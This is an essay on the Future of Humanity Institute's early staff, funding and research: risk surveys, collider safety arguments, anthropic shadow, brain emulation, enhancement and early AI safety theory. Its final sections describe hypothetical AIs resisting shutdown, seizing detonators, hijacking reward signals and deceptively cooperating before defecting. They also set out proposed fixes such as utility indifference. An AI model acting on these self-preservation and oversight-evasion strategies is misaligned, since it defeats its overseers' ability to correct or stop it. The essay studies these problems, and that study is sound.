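# The Future of Humanity Institute's early staff and research associates, 2008 to 2012

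## The institute, its staff and its money

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of humanity. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. It belonged to both the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, and the James Martin 21st Century School (later the Oxford Martin School), a new interdisciplinary body that paid for much of its early work. Between 2008 and 2012 its research staff ranged from two people to seven. With so few people, it mattered whether they studied many large risks and technologies or put artificial intelligence first. Often the same person did both at different times, and the staff did not divide into camps over the choice.

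The founding money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who became a futurist and then a philanthropist. According to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty, heard from the philosopher Julian Savulescu that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and made his own case to the university's development office. Staff later told a story that Oxford had seated Bostrom and Martin together at a donors' dinner. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) reports that Bostrom could no longer recall which dinner happened when, and stressed that there had been no single turning point. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. FHI's share was enough to fund a few people for three years.

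Bostrom's first web page for the Future of Humanity Institute had four research programmes on it. One dealt with global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. The worst of these are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Two programmes concerned human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or genetic methods to raise human abilities above their normal level; one was about how to do it and the other about its ethics. The remaining programme covered future technologies, and artificial intelligence appeared there as an example, next to molecular manufacturing. It also had room for puzzles about observation selection effects, the biases in evidence that arise because only some histories leave anyone alive to observe them. (No species can find in its own past a disaster that wiped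 it out, however common such disasters are.)

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Job Announcement* of 2007 listed the ethics of enhancement first among the institute's work streams. A 2009 advert listed global catastrophic risks first and enhancement last. The order of topics in a job advert is weak evidence of priorities, but the change fits Anders Sandberg's recollection in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg, who worked there from 2006 until it closed, recalls that enhancement was a major focus for the first few years and that work on it began to wind down by 2010.

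### Fellows and associates

A research fellow drew a salary from FHI. A research associate did not.

The fellows' contracts were short. The 2007 post paid between £25,889 and £31,840 a year and ended on 30 June 2009. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Vacancy* notice for the 2009 post offered £28,839 to £38,757 for two years. According to the fuller text in *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009), applicants could come from any discipline, and the fellow would run an independent programme of research, assist Bostrom with his, and do some examining and administration for the Faculty. Ough writes that fellows did not have to teach. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels, and Sandberg recalls that having to satisfy them constrained some hires.

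*SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala 2011), a comparison written for possible donors, is the clearest source on the associates' terms. It compares FHI with the Singularity Institute, the American AI-risk organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Kaj Sotala and his readers quoted at length from FHI's annual reports. One reader cited a page of the 2008–2009 report that describes associates as unsalaried. Another explained that the economist Robin Hanson was paid by George Mason University and the philosopher Toby Ord by an Oxford college where he taught.

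Even a commenter on the same page who followed FHI closely got this wrong, writing that FHI employed five research associates and naming Eric Mandelbaum and Rebecca Roache as former ones, when both had been salaried fellows. The number of names on FHI's website therefore did not reliably show how many people it paid.

### Who was there, and when

Most of the staff dates below come from the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a chronology that draws on FHI's own reports.

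| Name | Field | Role | Dates at FHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | Director | 2005–2024 |
| Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience | Research fellow | January 2006–2024 |
| Rebecca Roache | Philosophy, ethics of enhancement | Research fellow | From 2006; apparently gone by late 2011 |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand | Philosophy of risk | Research fellow | December 2006–October 2008 |
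| Eric Mandelbaum | Philosophy of mind | Postdoctoral research fellow | June 2010–July 2011 |
| Stuart Armstrong | Mathematics, AI safety | Research fellow | From September 2011 |
| Daniel Dewey | Computer science, AI safety | Research fellow | From 2012 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Genomics | Academic project manager | From September 2011 |
| Eric Drexler | Engineering, nanotechnology | Senior researcher; early terms unclear | From about 2011 |
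| Toby Ord | Philosophy | Research associate, later staff | Associate in 2011; date of move uncertain |
| Milan Ćirković | Astrophysics | Research associate | By 2011 |
| Robin Hanson | Economics | Research associate | By 2008 |
| Carl Shulman | AI risk | Research associate | Start date uncertain |
| Peter Taylor | Risk and insurance | Research associate | Probably by 2007 |

Sandberg was one of Bostrom's earliest hires and the only fellow who stayed through the whole period. His special interest was whole brain emulation, which means running a particular brain's function as software, based on a detailed scan. He interviewed in July 2005, and in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) he attributes his success in the interview to his range of knowledge and his ability to design websites, a skill unheard of in the philosophy faculty. The skill was useful in a group this size, and he built the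 site for FHI's first large project himself.

Armstrong probably joined FHI's staff in 2011, having already written for it. The *Timeline* gives September 2011 as his start date, and Sandberg also puts the hire in 2011, but the *link dump future of humanity institute technical reports*, a list on the forum LessWrong, includes an FHI report of his from 2010, *Utility Indifference*. In a passage Sotala quotes from its 2008–2010 achievements report, FHI lists its research staff as Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache and Mandelbaum, without Armstrong.

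Ord's exact dates are uncertain, but he was probably an unpaid research associate for most of these years and joined the payroll no earlier than autumn 2011. Ough calls him one of Bostrom's first selections, and he had written a paper with Bostrom by 2006. But the LessWrong Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists him as a research associate, and the remark about his college salary comes from the discussion of Sotala's post, published in late September 2011.

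Shulman has no firm starting date. He was an early contributor to *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that Hanson started in 2006 with FHI's support, and he was publishing with Bostrom by 2012. People with no post at FHI did both, so neither fact settles his status. Drexler's arrival in 2011 is plausible but not certain. Ough calls him an early hire without giving a year. The firmest evidence of his presence is a photograph in Sandberg's history, taken at a seminar in May 2012 where he discussed the limits of technological progress with Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch.

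Of the other research associates, Hanson was already listed with that title in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Speakers Biographies* for a 2008 conference, Ćirković edited a book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom that came out the same year, and Taylor started the Lighthill Risk Network, which aimed to bring scientific knowledge of risk to insurers. A Peter Taylor also appears in a list from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, as a fellow of a neighbouring programme on the ethics of the new biosciences. He may be the same man, in which case he had a post in Oxford while he was an unpaid associate of FHI.

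Apart from its associates, FHI had very few people. Hillerbrand left in October 2008, and Roache then went on maternity leave for about a year. Mandelbaum, whom FHI picked from more than 170 applicants, had been in the job for only two months when FHI wrote its report on 2008–2010, and left after thirteen months for a regular philosophy job. FHI pointed out that for half of the two years the report covered, its research staff consisted of Bostrom and Sandberg.

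FHI's next two hires, Armstrong and Dewey, were technical researchers in AI safety. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI was growing into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The title refers to an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. By November 2012, FHI had seven research staff.

### The money

Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists three grants to FHI from Martin or his School: $1,632,000 in 2005, £309,000 for 2009 to 2011, and an extension of £108,000 for 2012. The dollar grant was worth about £0.9 million at the 2005 exchange rate of roughly $1.80 to the pound. The School's support from 2006 to 2012 therefore comes to about £1.3 million, or a little under £200,000 a year.

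The Oxford Martin School has given two dates for the end of this support. Its page *The Future of Humanity Institute* states that direct funding ended in 2012, but its *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) states that it ran until 2015. Bostrom's list supports 2012 for FHI itself. The later date may include a separate programme that he directed within the School until 2014.

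Private donors supplied much of the rest. In the year to September 2009 they gave about £231,000, according to the annual report figures that a reader copied out under Sotala's post. One unnamed philanthropist gave £161,308 of this, about 70 per cent, though Bostrom's own list of grants has no matching entry. The Bright Horizons Foundation gave £46,072.

FHI's total budget is less clear. It reported that about half came from the School and half from philanthropists, so the same reader doubled the donations and got £462,000 for the year. This estimate is rough because it assumes that FHI's budget each year matched what donors gave that year. It also seems high for a staff of two or three. Another commenter estimated the salaries at about £180,000 and asked where the other £280,000 went. Replies suggested rent and other charges to the university, conferences, travel and pensions, which are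 plausible but probably don't cover all of it. FHI may have saved some of the money. The same commenter found that in 2006–2007 it had a budget of £263,113 and spent £135,815. A two-year postdoctoral post cost around $200,000, including office space, benefits and travel, and because FHI relied on short grants, it would have been risky to promise one before it had the money.

The source of the money also affected what FHI studied. Its first major project was ENHANCE, a study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding. The grant was worth about $3 million, though FHI was only part of the Oxford branch of the project. Sandberg writes that in these years the group sometimes had to research less relevant topics just to pay the bills. He also quotes a reply to potential donors with the same complaint, that without unrestricted gifts FHI had to seek academic funding,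 which came with work attached. Some of the early attention to enhancement surely came from conviction, since Bostrom had put two programmes on it into his first plan, but some came from the need for money.

In 2011 Bostrom obtained £1.2 million for a new Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, to run until 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. This gave the Programme slightly more money over about three years than the School gave FHI over seven. The Programme was formally separate from FHI, but Bostrom directed both and they worked closely together.

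The Programme also brought FHI a manager, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became its academic project manager in September 2011 while finishing a doctorate in genome evolution at Trinity College Dublin. His job was to run the research programme rather than do its research, though he later wrote a paper with Armstrong and Sotala on the record of AI predictions. He managed staff and budgets, advised policymakers and, from January 2013, raised money. In December 2012 he organised the Winter Intelligence Conference, which he describes in his *Curriculum Vitae* as the largest meeting held in Europe up to then on artificial general intelligence and its impacts.

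Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in his CV that he worked as a deputy director of FHI from 2011, two years before he had the matching title. By his account, he increased its full-time staff from five to sixteen and more than doubled its annual budget over the four years to 2015. He may have overstated his role, as people can in a CV, and Bostrom had won the Programme's grant before Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived. But somebody had to use the grants to create posts and organise conferences, and according to Ough, Bostrom protected his time for thinking and spent little time on relations with the Faculty.

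## The case for studying many risks and technologies

FHI worked on so many subjects mainly because nobody can tell which large risk deserves the most attention without comparing them, and few people had tried to do so when it opened. Sandberg quotes its first progress report, from April 2006, in which Bostrom called the agenda "opportunistic", meaning that FHI would take up questions that it could analyse and whose answers would help humanity most. The staff discussed how to choose among these questions from early on, and accepted that they should leave many worthy topics to other people or later generations. Much of their own work was exploratory. They would check whether anyone could study a topic at all, get a first result, and leave it to others once it had grown into a field.

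The same methods also applied to very different risks. An asteroid strike, an engineered virus and an accident in a physics laboratory have little in common physically, but anyone who studies them has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, or that would have left nobody to record it. Research on how to make such estimates applies to all three, which suited a group with so few researchers.

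Some precautions work against many disasters. Bostrom made this point at a policy workshop in July 2008, when he recommended larger stocks of food, which would help after a crop disease, a nuclear war or anything else that cut off trade (Tickell 2008, *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*).

### The 2008 book, conference and survey

Bostrom edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Ćirković of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. The 576-page book was published on 3 July 2008, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's website for it. Twenty-six experts wrote about natural disasters, nuclear war, terrorism, climate change, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology, AI and social collapse, and about general methods for predicting and managing catastrophes. The editors set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths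 or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review.

The conference followed on 17–20 July. *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Reason's news report from the event, says Bostrom thought the conference might be the first to cover the whole range of such risks. AI was one of several topics, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute.

During the conference FHI asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published these median answers:

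| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
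| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The ranking varies greatly with the size of the disaster. War ranked far above the other risks for a million deaths, but nanotechnology weapons and AI tied for first on extinction. Natural pandemics ranked second for a million deaths and almost last for extinction. The median estimate for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

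These numbers are not reliable estimates of the risks themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers about cognitive biases and did not state how many people had answered. They also left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some people left a blank to mean zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophe probably worry about it more than other experts do. The list of risks omitted climate disasters and asteroids, which respondents had to suggest themselves. When Bostrom later cited the 19 per cent figure, he warned that the respondents might not represent experts in general.

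The former diplomat Crispin Tickell chaired the policy workshop the day after the conference. Hanson spoke about social collapse, comparing a modern society to a person who trips on one stair and falls down the whole flight, because its parts depend so closely on each other that one failure sets off more. The workshop's advice to the British government included planning for several catastrophes at once, helping to stop the spread of highly enriched uranium, and using prediction markets and opposing teams of experts to assess risks.

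### When a safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, took up a problem with very low estimates of risk. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That number holds only if the report's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The report then gives P(X|A), the probability of X given A, but the public needs to know P(X), the probability of X overall:

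P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second the case where it has a flaw. Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, while the first is about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

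One in a thousand is a fairly generous guess at the rate of flaws. Biomedical journals retract about six in every 100,000 papers, but one statistical model suggested that they would retract between one and ten in every thousand if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. But physics may be more reliable than medicine.

Ord and colleagues distinguished three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The theory may be right but the model too simple. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Finally, the calculation may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece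 of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their test case was particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. A 1999 analysis had put the strange matter risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York State, at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the analysis's upper limit on the risk.

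They considered a 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider stronger because it had three layers of argument, each of which would still hold if the one before it failed. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the ones that cosmic rays make would already have done their damage. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

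Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that analysis, gave odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ at FHI's 2008 conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). By the reasoning in *Probing the Improbable*, a number that small is almost no guide to the real risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is much greater.

Ord and colleagues asked what people would have to believe to call the collider safe enough, without claiming that it was dangerous. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula has to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. With a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 per cent, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low. They concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final and that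 people from outside physics should join the next assessment, though they expected the collider to start without one.

That last probability is the weak point, because nobody knows how likely a disaster is if a safety argument fails, and the result scales with it. Ord and colleagues answered the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil by saying that no plausible mechanism links pencils to the end of the world, so *not* dropping one is just as likely to cause it. This works for pencils, but someone still has to judge how plausible a mechanism must be before it counts. They have a better reply to the worry that their own paper is wrong. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, the one in a billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

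### What survivors can learn from the past

The Large Hadron Collider began operating in late 2009 and has not destroyed the Earth. That may not be evidence that it is safe, because no one would be left to observe the alternative. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) raises this problem for all disasters that leave no witnesses.

Let P be the chance of a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. People can be alive today in two ways. Either there was no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and humanity came through, which has probability PQ. Among survivors, then, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

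PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption and 50 have one and survive it, so 50 of the 550 surviving planets have an eruption on record. The true chance is 5.5 times the frequency in the survivors' records. This ratio grows without limit as Q falls towards zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should place no confidence in the historical record when estimating the chance of events that would certainly kill everyone.

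They called the region of unobservable disasters the anthropic shadow. It would matter most for supervolcanoes and other hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. It matters less for asteroids, because astronomers can count the objects still in orbit. In the same paper, they also objected to a well-known argument that colliders must be safe because cosmic rays have hit the Earth and Moon at higher energies for billions of years. Their objection was that nobody would be here to make the argument if one of those collisions had destroyed the planet. Roache was not a coauthor, but they credited her close reading with significant improvements to the paper.

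In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that survivors need no such correction. He accepts that people who already know that P is 0.5 should expect a survivor's records to show an eruption in about one period out of eleven. But he denies that people who find one eruption in eleven periods should therefore conclude that P is 0.5.

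Suppose a species has lived through eleven periods with one eruption. If the chance of an eruption in each period is one-half, the chance of surviving that long is about 0.14 per cent. If it is one in eleven, the chance of surviving is about 39 per cent. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, even without the geological record. Survival and the single eruption together favour one in eleven over one-half by about 72 to 1. Somebody who tossed a bent coin eleven times and got one head would reach the same odds about the coin. The chance of surviving an eruption cancels out because it is the same on both hypotheses.

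Thomas also imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human with the same records knows everything relevant that she knows. He differs only in knowing that he is the human, which has no bearing on volcanoes.

The most detailed reply appeared in the comments on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a forum post that recommended the paper. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the answer shifts slightly if there are several inhabited planets and people reason as if they were a random member of some class of observers. In his example, the probability of the high-risk hypothesis was 0.385 instead of 0.357. Another commenter, Trammell, attributed this gap to the doomsday argument, a separate puzzle in which people infer from their early place in history that history will be short.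 Finnveden found this convincing. They agreed that a real shadow would probably appear if people compared themselves only with observers at the same stage of history, but Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for doing so.

Thomas seems to be right. *Anthropic Shadow* had become one of FHI's better-known results. Sandberg still called the effect an important bias in his 2024 history, and *A Pin and a Balloon* builds on it to argue that small human actions could set off an overdue catastrophe. *Probing the Improbable* took its best example of a flaw in a collider safety argument from Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2005 faulted earlier work for ignoring this same selection effect. If Thomas is right, the mistake was in their correction. Ord and colleagues would lose an example, but their thesis would hardly be weakened, because able people would have misjudged an argument about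 tiny risks for well over a decade.

### Emulating a brain

FHI explored Sandberg's special interest, whole brain emulation, in the same way. In May 2007 it invited experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to Oxford for two days to discuss what emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a 130-page roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They argued that even a low probability of emulation was worth investigating, because brains that people could copy like software might transform the economy.

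An emulation needs a scanner that records the brain's structure in enough detail, a way to turn the scans into a working model, and a computer that can run it. The main uncertainty is how much detail is needed. A coarse model treats whole regions or groups of cells as units. It needs less computing power, but its builders must understand what each unit does. A very fine model follows individual molecules, which are simpler to describe, but it needs an enormous amount of computing power. Workshop participants tended to expect that the right level would be in between, with a model of individual neurons and the signals they fire, perhaps including some of the chemistry inside and around each cell.

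Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that, if computers kept improving at their usual pace, they would be powerful enough to simulate a human brain as a network of firing neurons by 2019, and as a more detailed electrical model of its cells by 2033. The first date has passed, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Emulation also requires a sufficiently detailed scan of a whole human brain, which nobody has yet made.

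The field of brain emulation is still small. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its goals, and no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Sandberg is more positive about the field's progress, writing that many of the original participants returned for a follow-up workshop in 2023, and that much of what they had only imagined in 2007 was by then practical.

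*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats emulation as a separate route to human-level AI, with the advantage that scanning resolution and simulation speed are easier to measure than general ability. It attributes to the 2008 roadmap an estimate that emulation has a 50 per cent chance of success by 2064, but that figure may come from a simulation of emulation timelines that Sandberg published in 2014.

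### Human enhancement

In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg defined their subject broadly enough to include education, mental training and caffeine as well as drugs, brain stimulation and genetic changes. They doubted that the newer methods raised a wholly different kind of moral problem. They also complained that regulators approve drugs as treatments for diseases, so a company that wants to help healthy people think better has no clear way to get a drug approved.

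Roache and Sandberg's most controversial work was *Human Engineering and Climate Change* (2012), written with the philosopher S. Matthew Liao. It proposed that people might volunteer for biological changes that would reduce their effect on the climate. They could take a drug that made meat unpleasant to eat, have physically smaller children who would need less food and energy, or use drugs to increase their empathy. The paper also suggested that cognitive enhancement might lower birth rates. Liao, Sandberg and Roache thought such measures could be less risky than large-scale engineering of the climate.

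Many readers were appalled. The environmentalist Bill McKibben called these the worst climate solutions of all time. A practical objection is that people who won't eat less meat for the climate have little reason to take a drug that puts them off it. The paper answered that some people want to give up meat but lack the willpower. That is plausible for meat, but it doesn't apply to height, which parents would be choosing for their children.

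Roache had already defended this sort of speculation in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). Critics such as the philosopher Alfred Nordmann had complained that ethicists were wasting scarce moral concern on technologies that might never exist. Roache replied that if ethicists considered only present or probable problems, they would give scientists no guidance until it was too late, and would exclude some of the most important work in ethics. She thought ethicists should ask how valuable it is to think about a problem, which does not depend only on whether the problem is speculative.

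FHI applied much the same test when it wound down its work on enhancement. Sandberg writes that academics and the public were still very interested, but that the subject's likely impact over the coming years had begun to look minor compared with catastrophic risks and AI. He himself kept working on the ethics of neuroscience.

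## The case for putting artificial intelligence first

FHI's staff had discussed the dangers of AI for years before the subject became a core part of their academic work. Sandberg traces the change to Bostrom's book on existential risk. The risks from systems that could improve themselves needed far more analysis than Bostrom had expected, so the chapter on AI became a long research project and then *Superintelligence*. While Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, a study group at FHI discussed his drafts, and some of its members' ideas became separate papers.

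Sandberg dates the start of the turn to AI to the Winter Intelligence Conference of 14–17 January 2011, which he calls FHI's first conference explicitly focused on AI. Attendees received an early manuscript of the book, and Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk. But the programme was broader than Sandberg's description suggests. According to FHI's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* notice, the meeting brought together philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence, and one of its questions was what holds a person's experiences together. In the session on the future of AI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed how to make AI safe. According to a report quoted in *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, Moshe Looks of Google described how enormous data sets might lead to a statistical kind of intelligence, very different from the traditional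 idea of AI, and the field has since developed largely along those lines.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind, although many people assume it would be. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use that skill to help people, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

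The main objection comes from moral philosophy. If there are moral truths, and anyone who fully understands them wants to act on them, then a superintelligence would discover them and become good. David Hume would have denied that understanding is enough, because he thought beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume, so he offered other replies. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires.

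He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain normally unless it will happen on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. But the man could still be excellent at planning his week so that all his pain falls on Tuesday, and skill at planning is what matters for predicting what a powerful machine will do.

I think this answers the objection, but it leaves the thesis fairly modest, because showing that a mind is possible doesn't show that engineers will build it. Bostrom added that a simple goal would be easier to build into an AI than human values. That was reasonable in 2012, but developers now train AI on huge amounts of human writing, and it is much less clear that this method would more easily produce an AI whose goal is to count grains of sand than one with roughly human concerns.

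Bostrom's other claim, the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more digits if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown and to stop people from changing the goal. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help. Such a machine might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, then turn on them when another course would produce more.

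Bostrom argued that a machine might keep using resources even after finishing a limited task, such as making 32 paperclips, in answer to the objection that it should then stop. It might check that it had really made 32, and then check again, because each check would slightly raise its chance of having succeeded. The argument holds only if the agent gives up nothing it values by using the extra resources and has nothing better to do.

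Bostrom himself noted other limits to the thesis. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, or find that rivals had already taken the resources it could use. Intelligence is also not always worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself, and digests part of its own brain. The thesis is most worrying if there is a single superintelligence with no serious rivals, and Hanson doubted that there would be one.

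Bostrom thanked Armstrong, Ord, Roache and Sandberg for their comments on the paper, so some of the people who had worked on enhancement and on catastrophes in general were also helping with the case for putting AI first.

### Taking away the reason to resist

If so many goals give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, designers could try to change its goal to remove that reason. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a person ready to press the detonator if it turned against humanity. Normally, a clever AI that planned to defect would take control of the detonator first. But if it valued an explosion exactly as much as a successful defection, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan. It would probably leave the detonator alone, and people could still destroy the AI.

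The method applies to an agent that tries to maximize a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Suppose the agent's expected utility is 10 if a shutdown signal stays off and 2 if it comes on. If the signal has an even chance of coming on, the agent's expected utility is 6. Blocking the signal would raise this to 10, so the agent would give up as much as 4 units of utility to block it.

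Armstrong's solution is to add a compensating term to every outcome in which the signal comes on:

compensation = U(off) − U(on) = 10 − 2 = 8

Here U(off) and U(on) are the agent's original expected utilities in the two cases. If p is the probability of the signal, the agent now expects

p(2 + 8) + (1 − p)10 = 10

This is 10 whatever p is, so the agent gains nothing by preventing the signal or by causing it. Adding 8 to every outcome with the signal on does not change how the agent ranks those outcomes. The designers also don't need to understand the rest of the agent's utility function, which could be far too complicated for them.

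Armstrong recognized some of the problems himself. If the agent discovers that the signal cannot stay off, U(off) is an average over impossible outcomes, and the calculation divides zero by zero. He therefore suggested tying the signal to a quantum measurement, whose probability would stay fixed. An AI that redesigned itself might also find ways to defeat the purpose of indifference, even if it kept the compensating term.

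In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues found more serious problems. They wanted an agent that would shut down when someone pressed a button, would neither prevent nor cause the press, would ensure that any machines it built also obeyed the button, and would otherwise pursue its normal goal. They gave it one utility function for normal work and another that rewarded a safe shutdown, and added a compensating term to make the two cases equal.

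This agent shuts down when someone presses the button, but it has no reason to make its machines do so. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction equipment, and a slightly quicker version would ignore the button. With that version, a shutdown is worth −100 to the agent instead of 2, but the compensation rises from 8 to 110, so the total is still 10. The agent will therefore not accept even slightly slower software to keep the equipment under control. Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's later version avoids this failure but can still make an agent take bad gambles.

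The compensation can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays off only after heads. Its expected utility with the button off is then 10, and the compensation raises its utility with the button pressed to 10 as well. So the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that couldn't reach its button might do something destructive after bad news so that people would press it.

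Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the compensation might fix the coin problem, but they expected the problem with the construction equipment to be harder because it comes from the balancing itself. They concluded that nobody yet had a solution, and that even "shut down" was hard to define for a machine halfway through putting up a building. Still, Armstrong's paper had turned a vague worry about control into a problem that other people could work on and find mistakes in.

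Armstrong also studied AI that only answers questions. According to a Future of Humanity Institute abstract, he considered it safer than AI that can act, but still dangerous because it could manipulate people or make them dependent on it.

### Learning what people value

Dewey worked on the goal itself in *Learning What to Value* (2011), published before he joined FHI. He started from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in ways that bring it more reward. Let h be a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, and R(h) the total reward in that history. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

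Σₕ P(h | a) R(h)

People care about what the reward is supposed to measure, but this agent's goal is the reward itself. If it can take over the reward signal, it can score very highly without doing anything useful.

Dewey's alternative is an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and treats its experience as evidence. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h)

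For each history, the agent works out its value under each candidate utility function U. It weights each value by the probability that U is correct, given the evidence in that history, and adds the results. It then averages over histories, as the reward maximiser does.

Suppose a robot tidying a study finds some old letters. It thinks there is an even chance that its owner wants them gone, which would make throwing them away worth 10, and an even chance that the owner treasures them, which would make it worth −100. Throwing them away has an expected value of −45. If asking first reduces the value by 1, and the robot then throws them away only if the owner agrees, the expected value is half of 10, minus 1, or 4. The robot therefore asks, without a separate rule requiring it.

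The difficulty is in specifying P(U | h), which requires somebody to decide which utility functions are possible and what counts as evidence for them. A mistake there could be as bad as a mistake in the original goal. Soares and colleagues gave the example of an AI that learns how to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist people who tried to shut it down to stop it drugging everyone. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that an agent that learns values has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction if the instruction gives it information about which actions are good, but that programming errors can remove this reason.

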